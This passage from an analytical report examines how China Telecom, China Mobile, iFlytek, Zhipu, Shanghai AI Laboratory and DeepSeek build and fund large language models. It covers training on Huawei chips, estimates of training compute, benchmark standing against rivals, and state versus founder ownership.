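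Their report is about engineering and has no benchmark scores or token counts. Some of the missing information comes from MindSpore (2026), the team behind Huawei's software framework for training models, which reports that TeleAI trained the 105-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens in three stages. The first used general material such as web pages and books. The second had a larger share of science, mathematics and code, and the third used mainly synthetic data, including programming tasks that span a whole code repository. TeleAI then fine-tuned the model on selected examples and applied reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. It used fixed rules to check answers in mathematics and code, and separately trained models to score writing.

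RCR Wireless' *China Telecom built its own AI models with home-grown hardware* reports that China Telecom trained TeleChat3 in Shanghai's Lingang district on Huawei's Ascend 910B chips. Huawei had already described training a 718-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on its own chips in May 2025, so the article is not quite right to call TeleChat3 the first large-scale series of this type trained entirely on Chinese-designed chips. China Telecom did show that one of Huawei's customers could train such a model, but it had help from Huawei, which employs 17 of the TeleChat3 report's 54 authors.

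### Getting Huawei's chips to work

The report by Liu and colleagues is among the most detailed public accounts of what it takes to train a large model without Nvidia chips. The team first had to make sure the chips were calculating correctly, because different hardware rounds numbers differently and small errors can build up until training fails. In one project on thousands of chips, the model's error rate diverged between two kinds of hardware. The engineers compared the calculations step by step and found that the software frameworks applied weight decay, a training setting, differently.

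Another problem came from a power-saving feature. Ascend chips slow down when their tasks become very short, because this usually means they have little to do. Training a mixture-of-experts model produces many short tasks even under a heavy workload, so the chips kept slowing down during training. A firmware change made training on 4,096 chips 25–30% faster.

The other gains were smaller. Better scheduling of work between groups of chips added about 10%, and a new way of sending data between experts added about 15%. The team also wrote a tool that takes half a day to find a good way to divide a model among the chips, which had previously taken engineers about seven days.

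Nvidia's customers face some of these problems too, but they can draw on years of shared tools and experience. In a livestream reported in 量子位's *8192张昇腾训出285B大模型！权重开源，32页训练手册全公开* (2026), China Telecom's engineers said that almost all academic experience had been built up on CUDA, Nvidia's software, and that moving to a Chinese framework meant starting again from zero. The outlet co-hosted the livestream, so it had little reason to be critical, but the engineers were admitting a weakness.

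### How TeleChat3 compared with its rivals

MindSpore describes the flagship as equal to the industry's leading models in question answering, writing, mathematics, code and agent tasks. China Telecom claimed the model was close to the most advanced foreign ones, but RCR Wireless found no direct comparison with GPT-5 or Claude and advised scepticism until outsiders had tested it.

KrASIA's *China Telecom trains AI models on Huawei chips*, published in January 2026, says that the TeleChat3 models still trailed the leading American ones on key benchmarks. Cryptopolitan's *China Telecom touts country-first AI models based on MoE architecture* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B did better. The comparison is fair because GPT-OSS-120B is also a mixture of experts, with 117 billion parameters and 5.1 billion active per token. OpenAI released it for free in August 2025 and described it as nearly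 equal to o4-mini, a model from that April.

If that is right, TeleChat3 was at least eight months behind the frontier when it came out, and probably more, since o4-mini was not OpenAI's best model even in April. Epoch AI's index has no score for TeleChat3, so its distance from the best American and private Chinese models at its release has to be inferred.

### How much computing went into it

A simple rule estimates the arithmetic needed to train a model:

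training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

For each token, a model performs about two operations per active parameter to make its prediction, and training takes about four more to work out how each parameter should change. For TeleChat3's flagship, this gives

6 × (4.7 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 4.23 × 10²³ operations

Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B, released in September 2025, is a private model of similar design. NVIDIA's *Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking*, a reference page for developers, lists 3.9 billion active parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

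6 × (3.9 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 3.51 × 10²³ operations

China Telecom therefore used about 20% more computing than Alibaba. Two older models put these figures in perspective:

| Model | Released | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (operations) | Relative to TeleChat3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeleChat2-115B (China Telecom) | Sep 2024 | 115 billion | 10 trillion | 6.9 × 10²⁴ | 16.3 |
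| DeepSeek-V3 | Dec 2024 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 7.8 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B (Alibaba) | Sep 2025 | 3.9 billion | 15 trillion | 3.5 × 10²³ | 0.8 |
| TeleChat3-105B (China Telecom) | Dec 2025 | 4.7 billion | 15 trillion | 4.2 × 10²³ | 1 |

Qwen3-Next was one of Alibaba's economy models, while China Telecom presented TeleChat3-105B as its flagship. A year earlier, DeepSeek had used nearly eight times as much computing as TeleChat3-105B took. A shortage of chips doesn't explain why the flagship was so small. An Ascend 910B can perform about 320 trillion operations a second, so 4,096 of them running at 30% of that speed would have trained the model in under two weeks.

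The TeleChat2 row reflects worst on China Telecom. The company had the chips for a large training run in 2024, but TeleChat2 used about twice as much computing as DeepSeek-V3, which came out three months later. DeepSeek reported that V3 was comparable to GPT-4o, a level that TeleAI claimed only in July 2025, after further training. Part of the explanation is that DeepSeek had a better design. TeleChat2-115B uses all its parameters for every token, which takes more computing to reach a given level of ability than a mixture of experts like V3.

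The formula leaves out other things that affect a model's quality. It counts a token of spam the same as a token of good mathematics, and it excludes reinforcement learning and the many experiments that a developer runs before the final training run. It also underestimates the computation needed to train on very long documents. Because it measures the amount of arithmetic and not its price, it doesn't include the extra months that engineers spent on Huawei's software.

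### The Xing 4 models of 2026

China Telecom renamed its next generation of models Xing 4. It released a small version with 29 billion parameters in September 2026 and the weights of a larger one, Xing4.1-Preview, in November. It formally launched the larger model at a company conference on 4 December, according to *中国电信Xing4.1-Preview* (谭, 2026). The model has 285 billion parameters, uses 17 billion per token and accepts up to a million tokens at once.

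China Telecom's Xingchen AGI Lab reports in *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026) that training used 8,192 of Huawei's newer Ascend 910C chips, which together have about as much computing power as 6,100 Nvidia H100s. The cluster has less than a tenth as many 910Cs as Epoch AI's researchers believe are running at Huawei's Horinger campus, and less than a hundredth of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2. The lab doesn't give the number of training tokens. If it was 15 trillion again, training took 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations, more than three times as many as for TeleChat3's flagship but less than half as many as for DeepSeek-V3.

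The lab designed the model to suit the 910C chip, which is fast at multiplying large matrices but slower at other calculations and at moving data in and out of memory. The engineers therefore compared a 60-layer network with one of 45 wider layers, which spends more of its time on large multiplications. The wider network trained about 10% faster.

The lab also spread the model's parameters across the chips within each tightly connected group, and gave every group a full copy. The usual method instead divides a model's layers among groups of chips that pass results down a line, so some chips wait while others finish. In tests on 1,024 chips, the new arrangement and two other changes cut the time for one training step from 36.4 to 24.5 seconds.

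Several of the main ideas came from private developers. DeepSeek published the two techniques that let the model handle long texts with less computation. A third technique, which reuses some of that computation from one layer to the next, came from Zhipu, and Moonshot had shown how to use the Muon training algorithm on large models. The companies described these designs openly, so any competent developer can copy them. China Telecom's remaining disadvantage is therefore more likely to be in its data, its experience and the number of experiments it can run.

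The impressive performance figures from the November livestream come from the company itself. 量子位 reports that the 910C cluster first reached 60% of the efficiency of Nvidia chips with the same computing power, and later 93%. 智东西's *国芯训国模，真交卷了* (2026), an enthusiastic article by another technology outlet, says that a newly assembled cluster was usable only 81.8% of the time, and that engineers raised this to 99.1% after finding more than 150 hidden faults. 量子位 gives the final figure as over 96%. The two outlets may have been describing different clusters or periods.

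There is little evidence of the model's ability. *China Telecom Open-Sources a 285B AI Model Trained Entirely on Huawei Chips* (Faisal, 2026) reported on 29 November that China Telecom had not published any benchmark scores. According to the notes accompanying the weights, results would come with the official release, and readers should not trust other people's figures before then.

Some of those figures were favourable. In November, SuperCLUE, a Chinese testing organisation, ranked the model joint third for agent tasks, with 96.2 points against the leaders' 96.6, and third for coding, with 73.3. The agent scores are so close to full marks that the differences mean little. The coding result is more substantial, because Xing scored ten points more than the fourth-placed model.

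The models Xing was ranked against matter more than its position. Both leaders in the agent ranking, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, are lighter and cheaper versions of their developers' models, and so is the model that came fourth in coding. Tencent's Hy3, which tied with Xing on agent tasks, is a better match because it has 295 billion parameters and uses 21 billion per token. Matching a Tencent model of the same size shows that the state-owned phone company has made real progress since TeleChat3. But China's best private models trail the American frontier by six to nine months, and Xing probably trails by more because it is only level with their lighter versions.

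The lab is now training a model with more than a trillion parameters, and 量子位 describes some of the difficulties. At one point the larger model predicted text better than the 285-billion-parameter one but scored lower in tests. The engineers traced the lower scores to small numerical differences between the software that trains the model and the software that runs it. Those differences had not caused problems in the smaller model. Data that had caused no trouble before also made the larger model's training unstable.

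### China Mobile's Jiutian and iFlytek's Spark

China Mobile, with about 450,000 employees, is larger and richer than China Telecom but has accomplished less with general-purpose models. In 2025 it planned to spend 37.3 billion yuan ($5.1 billion) on computing infrastructure, a quarter of its capital budget, and its management said it would not cap spending on computers that run AI models. At the end of 2024 it reported AI computing power equal to about 30,000 H100s. Most of this serves its cloud customers and its own network.

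China Mobile's models, called Jiutian, include general models with 13.9 billion and 75 billion parameters and many versions for particular industries. In July 2025, the company also released small open models for mathematics and programming. It reported that the mathematics model, with 8 billion parameters, beat o1-mini and GPT-4o, the same two older models that China Telecom had chosen for comparison that month. That was a good result for such a small model, but it doesn't show that China Mobile can build a large one. Epoch AI, CAISI and Artificial Analysis measured China's progress using models from Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax, not Jiutian.

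China Mobile also has a stake in a third developer, iFlytek, a speech-technology company in Hefei. It bought 15% in 2012 and is still the largest single shareholder, with about 10%. iFlytek is not an SOE, because its founder, Liu Qingfeng, controls it through his own shares and those of allies who vote with him. But it sells much of its technology to schools, hospitals and local governments, which makes it a state-steered company in the sense used here.

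iFlytek has been on the American Entity List since 2019 and trains its Spark models on Huawei chips. It introduced a cluster of 10,000 of them with Huawei in October 2023, and in January 2025 it released Spark X1, a reasoning model trained on Chinese hardware. *China Telecom develops country’s first MoE models* names it with Huawei among the blacklisted companies that train this way.

iFlytek is a useful comparison with China Telecom because it uses the same chips and has similar customers, but its founder is in charge and it can reward staff with shares. Testers have not put its Spark model at the Chinese frontier either. This suggests that hardware and customers hold China Telecom back more than its ownership does. However, iFlytek is only one company, and it also has much less money than Alibaba or ByteDance.

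### Why the carriers trail private developers

The chips are the best-supported of the proposed causes. Both of China Telecom's technical reports describe months of work that a developer using Nvidia hardware would mostly have avoided. Beijing is only partly responsible. Officials press SOEs to buy Chinese technology, but American sanctions have also cut China Telecom off from advanced chips, according to RCR Wireless. A private owner would have faced the same sanctions, though it might have looked harder for ways around them, such as renting computers abroad.

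The computing figures for TeleChat2 show that the chips cannot explain everything. The needs of China Telecom's customers may explain some of the rest. GSMA's *Operator Best Practices AI Large Model Empowering Verticals Use Cases* (2024), a collection from the mobile industry's trade association, describes Chinese carriers using their models for government services in Heilongjiang, flood control in Ningxia, customer service and the preservation of Sichuanese dialects. The 2025 edition adds projects in energy and social security. These customers want a system that is reliable, keeps data in China and fits their existing software, so they have little reason to switch to a supplier whose model is better at advanced mathematics.

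China Telecom is also its own largest customer. 智东西 reports that an internal trial of its AI assistant covered more than 700,000 staff. One human resources employee used it to check nine long documents against thirteen spreadsheets, finishing a day's work in 20 minutes. The legal department used it to review more than 200 contracts in six months and halved the time spent on each. Such uses provide practical feedback, but employees cannot switch to a competitor's product, while DeepSeek and Moonshot have to win over programmers who can change models in minutes.

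SASAC's targets have a more mixed effect. Since 2023, SASAC has judged central SOEs on total profit and five ratios: debt to assets, return on equity, research spending, labour productivity and cash flow. The profit and return targets discourage spending on a model that may never recover its cost, but the research target encourages it. Because the research target measures spending rather than results, an SOE can meet it with a mediocre model. This suggests the targets are more likely to affect the quality of the research than the amount.

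Fear of failed investments is a common explanation, and managers have reason for it because, under the rules, SASAC can hold them responsible for losses caused by improper decisions even after they leave their posts. SASAC has tried to soften this. In late 2024 it told the venture funds of central SOEs that it would judge their investments as a whole and tolerate individual failures.

China Telecom, however, seems willing to take risks. In 2024 it started training a trillion-parameter model on chips with immature software, and it is doing so again. This is probably safer for its managers than it seems, because of how officials define success. If the purpose of a project is to show that Chinese chips can train a large model, the managers succeed when the run finishes, whatever the model scores. A private start-up that spent the same money on a model nobody wanted could go out of business.

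Limits on pay are the hardest explanation to test. The state restricts the salaries of SOE executives and ties each company's total wage bill to its profits and productivity. There are exceptions for scarce scientists, and SOEs do attract some well-known ones, such as Xuelong Li, a computer vision researcher who left a university to lead TeleAI. But an SOE would find it difficult to match the salary and shares that ByteDance or Tencent can offer an engineer. WireScreen's sorting of leading AI figures has no SOE category, which is consistent with a shortage of talent at SOEs but could also reflect the interests of whoever compiled the list. Public data on what TeleAI and its rivals pay their researchers would be stronger evidence.

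### Are the carriers supposed to build frontier models?

China Telecom's owner, SASAC, has given it different goals from DeepSeek's, although all these explanations assume that the two companies are trying to do the same thing. In February 2024 SASAC began an "AI+" campaign that told central SOEs to build computing capacity, collect industrial data and use AI in their own operations, all of which an SOE can do with someone else's model. Ten central SOEs pledged to open parts of their business to outside AI developers. SASAC also backed AI Huanxin, a platform led by China Mobile that gives central SOEs shared access to models, data sets and computing.

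China Telecom was the first phone company to adopt DeepSeek's models, according to RCR Wireless, and both it and China Mobile have since bought shares in DeepSeek. Their support for a competitor suggests that neither carrier is determined to build the leading model itself.

On this view, TeleChat and Xing are worth more as tests of Chinese hardware than as products. China Telecom is a large and patient customer for Huawei, and it finds faults in Huawei's chips and publishes the solutions. 第一财经's *中电信发布基于昇腾超节点训练千亿参数MoE大模型Xing4.1-Preview* (2026) carries Huawei's announcement of the model, in which Huawei presents it as proof of what its linked Ascend systems can do. China Telecom and Huawei are now jointly developing the next version of MindSpore, which other developers can use.

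Demand for such hardware is growing. Shipments of AI accelerators in China totalled 2.008 million in the first half of 2026, according to figures from the research firm IDC cited by 量子位. For the first time, more than half were specialised designs like Huawei's rather than graphics processors like Nvidia's. Huawei said in September that developers had trained more than 40 models from scratch on Ascend.

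It is hard to know how much of this is due to China Telecom, since Huawei and iFlytek had already trained large models on Ascend chips and American export controls would have pushed others to try. A successful run on 8,192 chips also doesn't prove that the same methods will work on the far larger clusters that American companies use. But private start-ups had little reason to spend years on this work while they could still get Nvidia chips. A state-owned carrier could afford to, because it has revenue from subscribers and its cloud business can sell DeepSeek's models to customers who want better models than its own.

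## Zhipu: from a state-funded laboratory to a listed company

One of the main techniques in China Telecom's Xing 4 came from Zhipu, a company that grew out of publicly funded research. Zhipu's founders came from Tsinghua University in Beijing. One of them, Tang Jie, also led the best-known model project at a laboratory funded by the Beijing city government. City governments later supplied most of the money in Zhipu's last funding round before it listed in Hong Kong. They own a sizeable share of Zhipu but do not control it.

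### Wu Dao 2.0

The laboratory was the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a non-profit institute that opened in 2018. By 2021 the Beijing government had put 340 million yuan (about $53 million) into it, according to VentureBeat. BAAI released its first Wu Dao model early that year and Wu Dao 2.0 in June. Feng reported in the *South China Morning Post* that more than 100 scientists worked on the second version, which could hold a conversation, write poems, interpret pictures and make up recipes. Tsinghua University says Tang, then a professor there and BAAI's academic vice director, led the work.

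Wu Dao 2.0 had 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3, and the *South China Morning Post* called it the world's most sophisticated language model. The parameter count made it seem more capable than it was, because Wu Dao 2.0, like TeleChat3, was a mixture of experts and used only some of its parameters for each token, whereas GPT-3 used all of them. BAAI's researchers had written FastMoE, software for training such models on ordinary graphics chips as well as on Chinese supercomputers.

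GovAI's *Trends in China's LLMs* treats parameter counts as only a rough proxy for performance. For example, another BAAI model, BaGuaLu, had 14.5 trillion parameters, 83 times as many as GPT-3. It demonstrated what a Chinese supercomputer could train but was never widely used. Tang's group had more success in August 2022 with GLM-130B, which had 7% as many parameters as Wu Dao 2.0 but used all of them for every token. Its developers reported that it beat GPT-3 on a range of English tests.

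Several people from the Wu Dao project later founded companies. Yang Zhilin, a former student of Tang's, founded Moonshot in 2023. Liu Zhiyuan and Zeng Guoyang started ModelBest, which makes small models that can run on phones. Huang Minlie, whose group built a dialogue model for the project, founded a chatbot company, and Zhipu later bought 95% of it for 73 million yuan.

Zhipu was founded in June 2019, almost two years before the first Wu Dao model, so the project helped the company grow but did not create it. In 2021 Zhipu gave about 5% of its stock to a company that uses BAAI's Chinese name, Zhiyuan, in return for intellectual property valued at 20.37 million yuan. That company, which is very probably BAAI's investment vehicle, sold part of its stake for 80 million yuan in August 2025 and still owned 0.21% of Zhipu after the listing. The public therefore earned a good return on the research,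 but a small one compared with Zhipu's later value.

### From Tsinghua to the Hong Kong exchange

Zhipu started with 10 million yuan in capital and sold knowledge graphs, databases that record how people, organisations and ideas are connected. It began work on its GLM language models in 2020. By May 2025 it had raised 8.36 billion yuan in eight rounds. For most of that time its main backers were private, including Legend Capital, Qiming, Meituan, Ant, Tencent and an investment arm of the Saudi oil company Aramco.

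Zhipu's shares began trading on 8 January 2026. Yicai Global's *Zhipu AI Soars in Hong Kong Stock Market Debut* describes the company as the first developer of large language models to go public. The offering raised more than HK$4.3 billion ($552 million), and the shares closed 12.4% above the offer price, which valued the company at HK$57.5 billion.

Zhipu needed the money because its research spending has far exceeded its revenue. The 2025 figures come from the *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* of Knowledge Atlas Technology, Zhipu's registered English name. All amounts are in millions of yuan.

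| Year | Revenue | Research and development | Loss | Research spending per yuan of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 57.4 | 84.4 | 143.7 | 1.5 |
| 2023 | 124.5 | 528.9 | 788.0 | 4.2 |
| 2024 | 312.4 | 2,195.4 | 2,958.0 | 7.0 |
| 2025 | 724.3 | 3,180.4 | 4,718.2 | 4.4 |

Zhipu's reported losses overstate how badly the business did. Before the listing, investors could demand their money back in some circumstances, so accountants counted their stakes as debt. This debt grew as the company became more valuable, which added to the reported losses. Excluding that effect, staff share awards and listing costs, Zhipu lost 3.18 billion yuan in 2025.

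The announcement divides revenue by product, not by customer type, so it does not show how much came from government offices and SOEs. The nearest measure is revenue from on-premises work, in which Zhipu installs a model on the customer's own computers. Public bodies and state banks often want this because their data is confidential. On-premises work made up 84.5% of revenue in 2024 and 73.7% in 2025. But private companies buy it too, and 11% of on-premises revenue in the first half of 2025 came from Malaysia and Singapore, so the state's share of Zhipu's sales was probably well below 73.7%.

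On-premises work brought in 88% of Zhipu's gross profit in 2025. Revenue from online services grew faster, almost quadrupling to 190 million yuan, but their profit margin was 19%, compared with 49% for on-premises work. Zhipu's subscription for programmers had more than 242,000 paying customers when the company announced its results. If the subscription business keeps growing, Zhipu will depend less on large institutions.

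In June 2026 Zhipu planned to raise another 15 billion yuan ($2.2 billion) on Shanghai's technology board, according to Caixin Global (2026). A month later the company was answering questions about the withdrawal of its preparatory filing for a mainland listing. It has also arranged to sell more new shares in Hong Kong.

### Who owns Zhipu and who votes

Eight shareholders who have agreed to vote together held 30.2% of Zhipu after the listing. They are five founders, a partnership that holds founders' stock and two partnerships that hold stock for employees. The chairman, Liu Debing, runs all three partnerships and so directs 23.1% of the votes, including those attached to the employees' stock.

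The 30.2% stake is less than a majority but far larger than any other shareholder's. It is also enough to block any decision that needs two-thirds of the votes, unless holders of more than 90% of the shares vote.

WireScreen puts the stake of government bodies at 4.9% and Tsinghua's at 3.5%. Public money accounts for more of the company than those two figures suggest. Eight funds that city or district governments mostly paid for held 14.6% after the listing:

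| Government behind the fund | Invested (million yuan) | Stake after listing |
|---|---|---|
| Wuqing district, Tianjin | 950 | 3.57% |
| Haidian district, Beijing | 500 | 1.88% |
| Zhuhai | 500 | 1.88% |
| Pudong district, Shanghai | 500 | 1.88% |
| City of Beijing | 400 | 1.81% |
| Hangzhou | 350 | 1.31% |
| Daxing district, Beijing | 300 | 1.13% |
| Chengdu high-tech zone | 300 | 1.13% |
| Total | 3,800 | 14.59% |

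Governments supplied nearly all the capital in seven of these funds and about two-thirds in the Tianjin fund. In proportion to that capital, governments therefore own about 13.4% of Zhipu through the funds. WireScreen's figure is probably lower because WireScreen counts government guidance funds and state enterprises separately from government bodies, as it does for Moonshot. Adding Tsinghua's 3.5% and the 1.5% that the national pension fund owns through Legend Capital brings the total public stake to about 18%.

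Private managers vote the shares of the Tianjin and Pudong funds, and nothing obliges the other public investors to vote together. Before the listing, investors had special rights, such as nominating directors and buying new shares first, but these had ended by the time trading began, so the city funds now have the same rights as any other shareholder. Zhipu is best described as a state-steered company, because governments influence it through funding and contracts but its founders control it.

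### What the cities asked for

Local governments usually want something for their own area when they invest, and in Zhipu's case this seems to have been a local subsidiary. Zhipu set up a company in Tianjin in October 2024 with a registered capital of 950 million yuan, and the Tianjin fund invested the same amount two months later. A Beijing subsidiary founded in September 2024 has a registered capital of 300 million yuan, which matches the Daxing fund's investment that December.

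Zhipu also opened subsidiaries in Zhuhai and Chengdu in December 2024, shortly before funds from those cities invested, and another in Zhejiang, Hangzhou's province, in February 2025. It said the Hangzhou investment would help it serve businesses in the region. Zhipu and its Pudong investors announced plans for AI infrastructure in Shanghai. A local subsidiary brings a city jobs, taxes and an association with a well-known company. It may leave Zhipu's managers with too much to oversee, but it doesn't give the city a say in how Zhipu designs its models.

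The city funds invested in Zhipu late, after private investors had taken more of the risk in earlier rounds. The funds supplied 3.6 billion of the 4.38 billion yuan raised in the final round, when investors already valued the company at 20 billion yuan. Chen reports that in July 2026 Xi Jinping urged investors to do the opposite and "invest early, invest small". The funds in the final round paid the equivalent of about HK$67 a share, roughly half the closing price on the first day of trading, but Chinese law bars them from selling until January 2027.

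### How good the GLM models are

GLM-5, released in February 2026, has 744 billion parameters and uses 40 billion of them per token. Zhipu trained it on 28.5 trillion tokens, which took about

6 × (40 × 10⁹) × (28.5 × 10¹²) = 6.8 × 10²⁴ operations

That is about twice as much computing as DeepSeek-V3 needed and 16 times as much as China Telecom's flagship TeleChat3, released two months earlier. Yet Zhipu's total research spending in 2025 was less than a tenth of what China Mobile had planned to spend on computing infrastructure that year.

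GLM-5 came close to the frontier on some tests. Zhipu reported that it scored 77.8% on SWE-bench Verified, which measures how well a model fixes real software bugs. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 had scored 76.8%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, then less than three months old, had scored 80.9%. A single programming test can understate the gap, because developers train their models heavily for this kind of task.

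Zhipu then released a new version every two or three months. GLM-5.2 came out in June with a million-token context window and a licence that lets anyone use it freely, according to Caijing's *智谱推出最新一代旗舰模型GLM5.2* (2026). GLM-5.3 followed on 14 August, and Caijing's *智谱发布GLM5.3模型* (2026) reported that Zhipu would publish the model's weights within two weeks. Barry found GLM-5.3 to be six to seven months behind the closed frontier on cybersecurity.

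Zhipu released GLM-5.4 on 23 November, after the delays that Reuters had reported. TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026) says that the model can interpret images, and that Zhipu had spent three months enlarging its models and developing a "Loop Transformer". Such designs generally pass each token through the same layers several times, so the model does more computation without more parameters. Zhipu published no benchmark results at first.

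The annual results had ranked the GLM series first in China, but on the Artificial Analysis index in December 2026, GLM-5.4 was five points behind MiniMax-M4, the best Chinese model, and 23 behind Claude Fable 5.2. Zhipu remains among the leading Chinese developers, roughly as far behind the frontier as the others or a little farther.

### The American Entity List

On 16 January 2025 the US Commerce Department added Zhipu and nine of its subsidiaries to the Entity List, saying their AI research was helping to modernise China's military. Zhipu replied that the decision had no factual basis. According to WireScreen, Zhipu was the only one of the five leading start-ups on a US restriction list in February 2025. BAAI joined the Entity List that March.

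Zhipu told investors that it had not relied on any products restricted by its US Entity List designation and expected no material harm. That is partly believable, because American rules already barred companies from selling the most advanced AI chips to any Chinese buyer. The designation mainly cut Zhipu off from products its rivals could still buy, such as weaker chips made for the Chinese market and some American software. It also made Zhipu a riskier partner for foreign suppliers and investors.

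Zhipu's later shortage of computing power is poor evidence of how much the US Entity List affected the company. Zhipu reported that demand had exceeded its computing capacity since February 2026, and it raised the price of using its models by 83%. Caixin Global reports that MiniMax, which was not on the list, raised prices for the same reason.

The sanctions did not drive Zhipu to state investors, because it already relied on them. Before the sanctions, three city and district funds had supplied 91% of the money in the December 2024 part of the final round. City funds supplied about 75% of the rest, which closed in May 2025.

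State shareholdings are unlikely to explain why Washington chose Zhipu. Government bodies have a look-through stake of 18.1% in Moonshot's operating company, about the same as the total public stake in Zhipu, but Washington did not list Moonshot. Zhipu's ties to the state were easier to see because it had public-sector customers, professors among its founders and a long association with BAAI. These visible ties probably did hurt Zhipu, but staying private offers only limited protection. In June 2026 the Defense Department added Alibaba and Baidu to a separate list of companies it links to the Chinese military.

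### A laboratory that stayed public

Shanghai AI Laboratory, which opened in 2020 with city government support, does not depend on selling its models. It develops the Intern family, which includes models for language, image interpretation and scientific work. In July 2025 it released Intern-S1, a model for scientists with 241 billion parameters. In the laboratory's own tests, the model beat OpenAI's o3 on chemistry questions but trailed it on graduate-level science questions in general.

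Much of Intern-S1's ability came from a private company. The laboratory started with Alibaba's Qwen3, which Alibaba had trained on 36 trillion tokens, added a component for images, and trained the result on 5 trillion more, about half of them scientific. It therefore did about an eighth of the total training:

5 ÷ (36 + 5) = 12%

The larger Intern-S1-Pro followed in February 2026, with about a trillion parameters, of which it uses 22 billion per token. This was a sensible use of public money, since another general model would have added little to those that Alibaba and DeepSeek already gave away. But it means that even these large models are not evidence that a public laboratory can build a frontier-level model from scratch. Outside testers also do not use Intern or China Mobile's Jiutian to measure China's progress.

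The laboratory does other work that a start-up has less reason to pay for. In July 2025 it and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, published a framework for managing the risks of frontier AI.

### Is the state better at research than at running companies?

The history of Zhipu and Moonshot suggests that the Chinese state is good at training researchers and funding early work, and should leave building products to companies. Tang taught at Tsinghua, a public university, and Yang studied there before attending Carnegie Mellon, a private American one. Both worked on a large model before ChatGPT made such projects popular. Private investors would have been reluctant to pay more than 100 scientists to do that work in 2021. Once the market existed, the founders could raise money, pay staff in shares and release models quickly, all of which is harder in a public institute.

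Microsoft's Beijing laboratory, however, has a strong claim to have trained China's AI leaders. More than three times as many people on The Wire China's list had worked for Microsoft as were working at Tsinghua. The founders of DeepSeek and MiniMax came from private companies, so experience at a state laboratory was not necessary. Wu Dao 2.0 also offers only mixed support for public research. It gave people experience with large models, but its sponsors celebrated its parameter count, which was a poor measure of ability, and the smaller GLM-130B was more useful.

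Zhipu's last fundraising also counts against the theory, because the state did well there at something other than early research. City funds kept the heavily loss-making company going until it could sell shares to the public, and they left its founders in charge.

The weakest part of the theory is the claim that the state cannot run a model developer, because no public laboratory has had Zhipu's task and resources. The 340 million yuan that Beijing had put into BAAI by 2021 is little more than a tenth of what Zhipu spent on research in 2025. Shanghai AI Laboratory has concentrated on science and China Telecom on Chinese hardware. Their models trail those of private companies, but neither has put most of its money into a single general-purpose model, as Zhipu has.

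## DeepSeek: a founder-controlled company with one voting state investor

DeepSeek, founded in Hangzhou in 2023, took no outside investment for almost three years because its founder, Liang Wenfeng, could pay for it himself. Zhipu, by contrast, raised money from outside investors in eight rounds before it listed. In 2026 DeepSeek raised about 156 billion yuan in two rounds, more than any other Chinese AI company. The investors included a national fund and the state telecom operators, but Liang kept more than 99% of the votes.

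### A laboratory paid for by a hedge fund

Liang made his money at his hedge fund, High-Flyer, which announced DeepSeek in May 2023 as a separate organisation that would try to build human-level AI as well as reproduce ChatGPT, according to *The Madness of High-Flyer* (于, 2023). The company was registered that July. A month later, a partnership called Ningbo Chengen became its registered investor, according to corporate records cited in Exovera's *DeepSeek (深度求索)* (2025).

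Liang told Yu that venture funds were a poor match for a company that put research first, because they need to sell their stakes eventually and so want products quickly. High-Flyer, which manages more than 70 billion yuan according to DoNews' *DeepSeek融资500亿*, could fund DeepSeek instead. A 1% management fee, a common rate, would bring in 700 million yuan a year on 70 billion yuan, and hedge funds also keep part of their clients' profits. DeepSeek put the cost of V3's final training run at $5.6 million, or about 40 million yuan. That figure excludes salaries and earlier experiments, and it prices the chips as if DeepSeek had rented them.

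The money let DeepSeek's researchers follow ideas with no obvious commercial use. In a 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet Waves, Liang said that staff could use the company's chips without asking permission. He said one of DeepSeek's best-known techniques, multi-head latent attention, began as a young researcher's own idea, which a team spent months developing. A language model normally stores a large set of numbers for every earlier word fragment in a conversation. The technique compresses these numbers, so the model needs less memory and costs less to run. DeepSeek published the method and the weights of its main models, and did not release a chatbot app until January 2025.

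Liang also hired differently from most of his competitors. He said in 2023 that new graduates and people with a year or two of experience filled most of the core technical jobs. According to a Chinese transcript of his 2026 meeting with investors, he said that DeepSeek has no performance targets and hardly any formal organisation, and that none of its first few dozen employees joined to get rich. DeepSeek has not confirmed the transcript, but the remarks in it are consistent with his earlier interviews.

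*DeepSeek完成500亿元创纪录融资，交易架构设计特殊* (陈, 2026) reports that many people in Chinese AI believe R1 was possible because no outside investor was pressing for revenue. This is plausible, but DeepSeek also had about 10,000 Nvidia chips that High-Flyer had bought before the American export controls. Moonshot has had venture investors since its first year and later produced models of similar quality, so a company did not need to be free of outside investors to build a strong model. The lack of outside investors probably had more influence on what DeepSeek chose to work on and to give away.

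### The June 2026 round

DeepSeek began looking for outside money in April 2026 and raised about 51 billion yuan in a round that closed in June. Liang contributed the most, at 20 billion. Tencent put in 10 billion and the battery maker CATL 5 billion, while JD.com, NetEase and the venture firm IDG Capital invested 3 billion each. According to *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026), many had expected the state's semiconductor fund, known as the Big Fund, to lead the round. The state instead contributed about 1 billion yuan, or 2% of the total, through the national AI fund. According to the investment database Fundable, that fund started in January 2025 with 60.06 billion yuan. Nearly all of its capital came from the Big Fund's third phase.

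The commercial investors could not buy shares in DeepSeek directly, so they put their money into a limited partnership, Hangzhou Chengli, which bought the shares. Liang manages the partnership, so he casts its votes. The investors agreed not to sell for five years unless DeepSeek lists on a stock exchange sooner. 陈 reports that in return they receive financial information and may buy into later rounds before new investors. Liang's team also insisted on knowing who stood behind each investing fund.

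The national AI fund was the only investor to buy its shares directly. It received voting rights and did not agree to a lock-up. The July company register, described in 东方财富网's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026), lists the partnership as holding 8.52% of DeepSeek and the fund as holding 0.28%.

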